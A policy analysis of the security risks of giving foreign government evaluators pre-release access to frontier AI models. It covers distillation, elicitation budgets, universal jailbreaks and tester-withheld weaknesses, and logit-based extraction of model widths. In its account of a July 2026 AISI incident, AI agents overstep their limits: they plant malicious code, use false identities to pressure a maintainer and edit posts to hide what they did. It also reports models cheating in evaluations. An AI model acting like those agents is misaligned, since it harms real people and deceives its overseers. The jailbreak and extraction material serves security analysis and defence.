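Larger numbers followed in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists seven accused laboratories and attributes 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's chain of thought to one Alibaba campaign. That is more than eleven times MiniMax's total, though the figure is second-hand, since the source is a short summary of a press report.

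By October, Anthropic had reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). If the reduction lasts, the evaluator's outputs become more valuable to a rival, because the rival can harvest less data elsewhere.

### How much a test yields

If an evaluator runs 500 tasks ten times each and the model writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, the test yields 100 million tokens. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, its campaign yielded 26 billion tokens, and the test would produce about 0.4% as many.

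Both averages are assumptions. Lambert supposes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would shrink the test's share considerably. Other changes enlarge it:

| Assumption | Test | Campaign | Test as a share of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 million | 26 billion | 0.4% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange | 100 million | 130 to 325 billion | 0.03 to 0.08% |
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges instead of MiniMax's | 100 million | 300 million | 33% |
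| Ten cyber-range attempts of 100 million tokens each | 1 billion | 26 billion | 4% |
| Defences cut the campaign's yield by 90 to 99% | 100 million | 260 million to 2.6 billion | 4 to 38% |

The fourth row uses the token limit from the AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview. A model may not reach the limit, and many of the tokens it uses can be earlier text that it rereads, so 1 billion tokens of new material is a high estimate.

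An honest test therefore yields far less data than a large campaign, although the gap narrows when developers defend themselves well. An evaluator who set out to harvest data could collect more, but reaching 26 billion tokens in four weeks would require about 10,700 tokens per second, day and night. The developer would see that in its logs and could prevent it by limiting queries.

Many of the test's tokens would be raw reasoning, which makes them more useful for training than the campaign's. But ten attempts at one task repeat much of the same material, and failed attempts are less useful than successful ones. If the model solves 300 of the 500 tasks at least once, a rival gets correct solutions to 300 different problems.

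The evaluator also wrote or commissioned those problems itself. According to Lambert, good prompts are often the hardest part of a training set to get, especially prompts that come with an environment in which a model can be trained. A government that has built a realistic cyber range can use it to train its own country's models without access to an American one, so the range's training value does not come from that access.

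### What a small set of examples can do

Counting tokens understates the value of a test's outputs to a rival if a few good examples produce most of the improvement. The best-known evidence for this is *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, from early 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, collected reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on them. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 50%. Training on 1,000 random examples from the same pool gave 37%, and training on all 59,000 gave 53%.

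The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50% and 53% is one problem. The rise from 27% to 50% is seven problems, which is harder to attribute to chance. A test with 5,000 attempts has more examples than the s1 set.

DeepSeek used much more data, about 800,000 samples, when it distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones in January 2025. Roughly 600,000 of the samples involved reasoning. For a small model, distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same competition, while a model of that size that DeepSeek trained only with reinforcement learning scored 47%.

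Later work mostly used larger sets. In mid-2025, OpenThoughts, an open project that compared recipes for reasoning data, was still getting better results as its set grew to 1.2 million examples. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, contained about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. The hypothetical test would supply 0.5% of the Olmo 3 set. In 2026, Lambert estimated that fine-tuning sets usually contain around a million prompts.

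The results are compatible if small sets of examples mainly bring out what a model can already do. The Qwen model in the s1 study had probably already learned most of the mathematics it needed, and the examples taught it to reason at length before answering. In 2026 a rival doesn't need a secret foreign model to teach this, because models that show their reasoning are easy to find and download.

The most capable model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that the leading open projects had great difficulty updating their training recipes to use the most capable models, and that the best teacher was often a smaller model and a surprising choice. Even a teacher that suits the task can make the student model worse in unexpected ways, so a rival has to experiment before transcripts from a new model become useful.

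A small set of outputs could still matter where the tested model can do something that no available model can. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A rival could collect some solutions and fine-tune its own model on them so that it succeeds occasionally. Reinforcement learning could then build on those successes. Government testers concentrate on capabilities that available models lack. Full records of GPT-6.2 Astra taking over the Zero Energy network would show a rival's model how to complete a kind of attack that it may never have completed on its own.

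Twelve successful runs on one network are a narrow basis for training, and the rival would still need many other networks for its model to practise on. The outputs of an ordinary test would probably add little to the general ability of a rival's model if the rival can already buy or extract answers. If the tested model is the only one with a dangerous speciality, a few hundred complete records could save the rival some work in that area, though no public experiment has measured how much.

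### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

Each additional source of model outputs matters more if distillation accounts for most of China's AI progress. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article also cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Officials and researchers disagree about how Chinese companies stay so close with so much less computing capacity.

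Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the US government's position in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. He described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Asia Times), and he thought their abilities may not hold up over time (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

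The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and has no connection with the testers at CAISI.) The agencies called distillation the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. By their account, these companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had saved much time and money. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

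Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, a month after R1. It also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, which may explain some of the entries. The public list is weak evidence that distillation produced the original R1, though the mismatch does not disprove the campaign.

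Moonshot's Kimi K3 raises a similar problem. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had used significant Fable 5 data to train K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, as the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence.

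Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came too late to have likely affected K3. Moonshot could have begun collecting answers at once, as MiniMax did in its own campaign, but it would then have needed time to filter them, train on them and fix whatever the new data made worse. Two weeks might be enough for a late adjustment to a nearly finished model. Pre-release access would have added another four weeks, tripling that time, so early outputs can matter when two launches fall close together.

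Anthropic's position is close to the government's. It wrote in February that the rapid advances of the accused laboratories "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It uses this claim to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. If Chinese companies owe their progress to American outputs, that progress does not show that the controls have failed. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic published only exchange counts and descriptions of the traffic, which do not show how much the models trained on American outputs improved.

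Lambert accepts that distillation is useful but doubts it is crucial. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model, though he thought the combined volume from Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important. When fine-tuning on examples was the main step after initial training, good examples made a large difference. Developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning, where a model must generate its own attempts, and another company's outputs can't replace those.

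Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, reaches a similar conclusion. He says distilled data mainly provides a "cold start", meaning enough initial skill for a model to succeed sometimes, so that training has successes to reinforce. The cold start is optional, since DeepSeek trained one early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, although the process was less efficient and the results were somewhat odd. In Millidge's experience, the usual bottlenecks are varied practice environments, reliable checking of answers and good engineering, which a laboratory has to build for itself.

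Millidge adds that American companies pay human experts large sums to write out their reasoning, and that Chinese companies could do the same but distil because it is cheaper. A writer for the newsletter Interconnected visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and found that China did not yet have a comparable data industry. He expected one to develop if demand arose, which would make losing access to American models a temporary setback.

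Interconnected also predicted that laboratories inside large companies, such as Alibaba's and Xiaomi's, would depend on distillation much less, because they have data from other parts of the business. The later accusations count against this. The agencies named Alibaba in September, and the largest campaign in ClawBeat's summary is Alibaba's. However, a company may distil heavily without depending on it if distillation is cheap.

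Millidge and the agencies disagree partly because they address different questions. Millidge asks whether Chinese progress would stop or slow sharply without American outputs, and has good reasons to think it would not. The agencies emphasise the time and money those outputs save. Millidge's own account of the cold start implies some saving, and DeepSeek's results with small student models suggest that the saving can be large at that size. For a company short of chips, that saving may determine how soon a model is ready.

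The sceptics have interests too, since Lambert builds open models with outputs from other models and Millidge says that Zyphra distils. Still, their technical explanation fits how developers train models in 2026 better than the claim that distillation is the core of six companies' strategies. It also fits Sokhansanj's observation that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax and is still among China's strongest developers. This is only suggestive, because OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of harvesting its models as well.

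A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, November 2026) presents a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The records show that distillation has moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with government encouragement. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. A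 former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

Like the researchers, the people Reuters interviewed were divided over how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official who knew about talks with Chinese regulators in July said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents partly support the official's account by showing that the practice is widespread, but they don't measure its effect on the strongest Chinese models.

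Measuring that effect would require training the same student model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results. Sokhansanj proposed in July that CAISI study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and which kinds of access matter most. CAISI no longer publishes its research, so any findings may stay inside the government.

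## How to draw out dangerous abilities and where safeguards fail

Testers learn which tools and budgets get the most from a model and which kinds of request get past its safeguards. This knowledge is useful even without the model's outputs. During the test, they can also use a capable model, sometimes with no safeguards.

### Getting the most out of a model

AISI measures hacking ability partly by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the strongest models at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 14 hours with 50 million, so a tester who used only the smaller budget would have badly underestimated them.

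Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the testing company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a little over 5 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

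More attempts also help. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Five attempts at 30% give an 83% chance of at least one success, for about $50, while five at 5% give 23%. The formula overestimates this chance when a model fails the same way every time. But an attacker often needs only one success, so for some threats the chance of at least one success is more informative than the average score.

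A model gains more from extra attempts if it learns whether the last one worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers added 9 percentage points without feedback and 25 when the model was told whether each answer was right. Hacking often provides this feedback, because a break-in either works or fails. On a medical benchmark, raising the token budget to 10 million added almost nothing.

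Better tools and instructions also raise scores. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how two weeks of concentrated work on the software around one leading model raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Some evaluators get less than two weeks for a whole pre-release test, so they have to reuse most of this software from work on earlier models.

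Testers also have to tell real successes from false ones. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Whether the skill works on a rival's models

Much of the skill of drawing out a model's abilities applies to other models too. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods: larger budgets, automatic summaries of earlier work when a model ran short of context space, and repeated submissions. They used the same setup for Anthropic and OpenAI models, and newer models from both companies usually did better at large budgets.

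But elicitation can only bring out abilities that a model has, so a rival with a weaker model gains less from it. In AISI's tests, older models made less use of extra tokens. The strongest models could not make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size for hacking tests until November 2025.

China's best downloadable models have probably passed that point. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so its closed equivalents date from roughly November 2025 to February 2026. Larger budgets should therefore help it too, although this is inferred from release dates, not measured.

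A rival can learn most of this without testing an American model. AISI publishes its findings and gives away its testing software, Inspect, and a Chinese laboratory can practise on its own models. Access to an unreleased model adds details about that model, such as which tools suit it and the budget at which its score stops rising. These details help with using or measuring that model, but are less useful for models trained differently. Access would therefore probably improve a rival's elicitation skill only a little, and would help most if the rival had few experienced testers.

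### How long safeguards hold against expert testers

A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of malicious requests to a given model, but it may fail on another model. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI's best-known comparison involves two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's. Results on safeguards against hacking followed in 2026 for two OpenAI models. The Decoder reported how long it took to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards, and the security site Penligent summarised what OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-5.6.

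| Model | Type of request | Time to find a universal jailbreak | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness was enough |
| Later unnamed model | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | The tester had to develop a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged |
| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Hours, for some | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch |

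The time testers need to get past safeguards does not show a steady trend, because the developers, the requests and the testers' methods vary. Protection can also vary widely within one model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other requests to the same model. Across different developers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

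Greater ability does not make a model much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to the effort that developers put into their defences.

Seven hours of an expert's time costs a state very little. If its own specialists could defeat the released model in a day or two, learning a jailbreak from a test would save them only that long. The saving could be greater than these times suggest, because evaluators have advantages that an outside attacker lacks. They may know how the filters work and be able to switch them off one at a time, and they don't risk having the developer close their accounts. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to the filters can reveal ways around them that would help an adversary.

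### Reported and withheld weaknesses

When a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer can fix the weakness before launch. In the system card (safety document) published with GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. According to Penligent, OpenAI did this for the specific attacks testers reported before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

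OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI defeated them, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Reporting a jailbreak therefore makes it less useful but may not make it useless, because the tester still knows where the safeguards were weak and a variation may get past the fix.

Later models can benefit from the same reports. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, but the figures do not show how much outside testers contributed.

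If the tester keeps a jailbreak secret, it still works after launch because the developer doesn't know to fix it. The tester's government can then use the public product for purposes that the safeguards are meant to prevent, until someone else reports the weakness or the developer happens to close it. If the chance of that were 20% each month, the jailbreak would last five months on average.

The developer may be unable to tell a tester who found nothing from one who found a weakness and kept quiet. A tester who found ten weaknesses could also report nine, earn the developer's trust and withhold the tenth. A disclosure agreement cannot prevent this unless the developer can check what the tester found.

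Jailbreaks can also have political consequences. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the problem was addressed. (Moonshot's employee gave 1 July as the launch date, but that was the relaunch.) A rival that kept such a jailbreak secret could reveal it when it chose and perhaps disrupt a competitor's launch.

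### Whether one model's weakness appears in others

Some jailbreaks can work even on models that the tester has never seen, which makes them more useful. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that attacks built using small open models also worked on several commercial ones, though rarely on Claude. Those commercial models lacked the layers of filters that developers have added since, so the result is weak evidence about models in 2026.

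AISI has not published how often the same jailbreak works on different developers' models. Its 10-minute result shows that a known weakness can survive in a new model. OpenAI checks for old jailbreaks, which suggests it thinks they could reappear in later versions of its models.

There is better evidence that methods for finding weaknesses carry over between models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The jailbreaks may differ between models, but testers can reuse the technique. Models may also share a type of weakness. For instance, a filter may miss harmful exchanges that the model it monitors can interpret but the filter can't. Any developer that pairs a strong model with a weaker filter faces this problem.

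A government that tests models from several companies is well placed to find such patterns because it can try the same approach on all of them. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that evaluators who work with several developers may unintentionally pass unwritten knowledge from one to another.

### Using the model during the test

Evaluators given a helpful-only model without filters could use it to cause harm for as long as the test lasts. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help carry out a cyberattack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) also treats weaponisation as a possible outcome of the security risks it lists, although its framework covers private evaluators, not governments.

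The most valuable use would probably be searching for flaws in software that other countries depend on. Models are already good at this. The AI Security Institute reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities on its own, work that takes professionals days. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its model for security researchers, to find serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system, a widely used database and an operating system kernel. OpenAI is working with others to disclose and repair these flaws, but a hostile state could keep such flaws secret and use them to break in.

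A state that used the model to find software flaws could keep exploiting each one after its access ended, until the software's maker fixed it and customers installed the update. Suppose the state ran 100 searches a day for 20 business days, at the $10 average from AISI's hacking tests. The 2,000 searches would cost $20,000, and if one in 200 found a serious flaw, the state would have ten. The success rate is invented, and searching a large program could cost far more, but even at 100 times the price, the total of $2 million would be small for an intelligence agency.

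A state that uses early access to search for flaws gains only those it could not have found with its own staff and models. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. The four-to-seven-month gap for other Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long such a head start might last. It would end sooner if defenders received the same model and found the same flaws. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first. But a hostile government that tested such a model before defenders had it could search for flaws before they did.

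### The July 2026 incident at AISI

A test can unintentionally affect outsiders. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in all. It gave the models internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that models took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

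In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attempts from succeeding.

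The activity began on 25 July and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live. It has since begun to introduce such monitoring and to tighten control of internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the test twice, both times in the same run out of 35. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that error.

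AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the model was treating the people it contacted as real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes published reasoning in which the model judged that GitHub was probably real, yet seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

GPT-5.6 was already on sale and Anthropic was supplying Mythos to trusted organisations, so neither model was strictly unreleased. Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of these, in January 2026, did involve an unreleased model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth because it left out some tests in which the model had internet access.

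These were accidents, and the evaluators or developers who discovered them disclosed them. A state planning an attack could choose the target, give the model clear instructions and hide what it had done. AISI's own security staff raised the alarm in July, which a hostile evaluator's staff would not do. Anthropic's incomplete search suggests that a developer can overlook misuse even when it has the records.

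### What defenders and other developers gain

The same knowledge helps defenders of computer systems. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare before criminals get the same ability. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on ways for defenders to use advanced models. In July 2026, AISI engineers described using frontier models to look for configuration errors in the institute's own research platform.

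Other developers learn from published results too. They could see from the comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours that investment in safeguards can make a large difference, and the comparison didn't reveal how to get through those safeguards. From AISI's work on token budgets, they learned that their own tests might be missing dangerous abilities. After the July incident, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Developers and evaluators can consider this before giving such a model internet access.

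Outside testers also find weaknesses that developers miss. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to one Nvidia A100 chip running for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AISI's testers still found jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. If AISI had not tested the model, some of those weaknesses would probably have reached the public version, where any state could have looked for them. Refusing a test therefore harms security when the evaluator would have reported what it found. Refusing a hostile evaluator does much less harm, because the developer could not rely on it to report the weaknesses most useful to an attacker.

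## Clues to architecture and training

Developers of closed models usually don't disclose the number of weights, the arrangement of the layers or the training methods. A tester can estimate some of this by using the model, and can calculate one part almost exactly from the scores the model gives to tokens. The tester can learn the rest only if the developer's documents or staff disclose it.

### Speed, price and long prompts

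A model's speed limits its size, because the hardware must read from memory every weight that the model uses for a token. Suppose a group of chips reads 20 terabytes per second and the model writes 100 tokens per second. The chips can then read at most 200 gigabytes per token, or 200 billion weights at one byte each. If the developer stores each weight in half a byte, the limit doubles to 400 billion, and with twice as many chips it doubles again. Outsiders usually don't know how many bytes each weight takes or how many chips the developer uses. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more.

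Evaluators can also infer little from a model's speed about the weights it does not use for a given token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion per token.

Price is a weaker clue. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the prices of large models whose sizes are published and found no simple relationship between price and either total or active weights. Companies also set prices to match competitors.

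The time a model takes to begin answering long prompts gives a hint about its design. In traditional full attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. With newer methods, it grows more slowly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, timed how long four models took to begin answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, an extra 10,000 tokens added about 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds to one of a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they added about 0.13 seconds at any length. Claude Opus 5 looked similar to Sonnet, but its timings were too noisy to be sure.

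Prices fit this pattern, since OpenAI doubles its input price once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens and Anthropic does not. Epoch AI infers that Claude relies much less on full attention to handle long prompts. A rival gains little from knowing this, because Chinese developers have already published designs that limit full attention. For every layer of full attention, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 both use three layers of a kind that needs less compute.

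The way a model divides text into tokens can link it to other models. Epoch AI's prompts had the same token count on both GPT-5.6 models, and likewise on both Claude models, which is consistent with each pair sharing a vocabulary. If an unreleased model gives a different count from its predecessor for the same text, the developer has probably changed the vocabulary, which usually means training a new model from scratch.

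Pre-release access only lets an evaluator take these measurements sooner, and they may be less accurate before launch because a test server may not run at the same speed as the public service.

### Memorised facts and shared mistakes

A model needs weights to store facts, so the number of obscure facts it can state correctly is a clue to its size. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, from capital cities to the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and tested 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

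A small error in the score greatly changes the estimated size. If a model scores 10 points too low, the estimate is too small by a factor of 10^(10/15.9), or about 4.3. Li's 90% band runs from about a third to about three times each estimate.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it recalls famous texts. The test gives the model a few words from a book such as *Alice in Wonderland* and has it supply the next one, which larger models do better. The result is a minimum size. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the true size was never below the minimum, but the minimum ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

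| Model | Li's estimate, in weights | Li's 90% band | Nikolić's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |

The two methods don't contradict each other, but for GPT-4.1 they leave a range from 111 billion to nearly 7 trillion.

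The band does not cover mistakes in the method. Li's first version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights. Two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said otherwise, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Their corrections lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they took as evidence that the method is fragile, not as the model's true size. Li's revised version gives 4.7 trillion.

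Refusals also distort the results. The estimated size of Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion weights in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later model declining to answer more often. An evaluator with AL1 access might avoid this by testing a checkpoint from before the developer trained the model to be so cautious.

Shared wrong answers are another clue, because versions of one model often invent the same false answer to an obscure question, while separately trained models almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the hardest questions that both got wrong. For models from different companies, the typical figure was zero. The overlap was below 10% between each version and the next from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model or changed it heavily each time. Most of these comparisons used a few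 dozen questions or fewer.

A rival would learn from the result how often a competitor pays for a major training run. Knowing a model's size would also be useful. Nikolić points out that without it, someone can't tell whether the model is better because of clever methods, better data or simply more weights. Knowing the reason would help a rival decide what to spend money on, but a size estimate that may be wrong by a factor of three or more is often too imprecise to reveal it.

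### What token scores reveal about the final layer

In 2024 researchers showed that token scores, or logits, could be used to find a language model's exact width. The width, h, is the length of the hidden vector, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far just before the model scores the possible next tokens. The final layer is a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h numbers in each row. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds up the results.

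Suppose that a model has only five tokens and that h = 2:

| Token | Weights (secret) | Logit for prompt 1 | Logit for prompt 2 | Logit for prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2, −1 | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| E | −1, 3 | 1 | 8 | 15 |

The hidden vectors, also secret, are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5). The logit for token E on prompt 2 is −1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 8.

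An outsider who sees only the logits can still notice that every logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1. The same kind of formula would work for any further prompt, because two hidden numbers can produce only two independent lists of logits. The number of independent lists is called the rank, and here it equals h. In a real model, the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens and h may be several thousand, but after h independent lists, every new one is still a combination of earlier ones.

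Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore used singular values in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). These measure how much each independent direction contributes to the data, and they drop sharply after the last real direction. For an open model with a width of 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 lists were enough for the method to estimate the width as 2,047.

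OpenAI's customers could see log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not the full list of logits, but they could add a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five, and compared each with the token that would have ranked first without the bonus. They repeated this across the vocabulary to rebuild the full list. OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the widths.

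| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the final layer's weights, apart from an ambiguity that nobody can remove, because different tables of weights, paired with different hidden vectors, produce identical logits. The final layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, it contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

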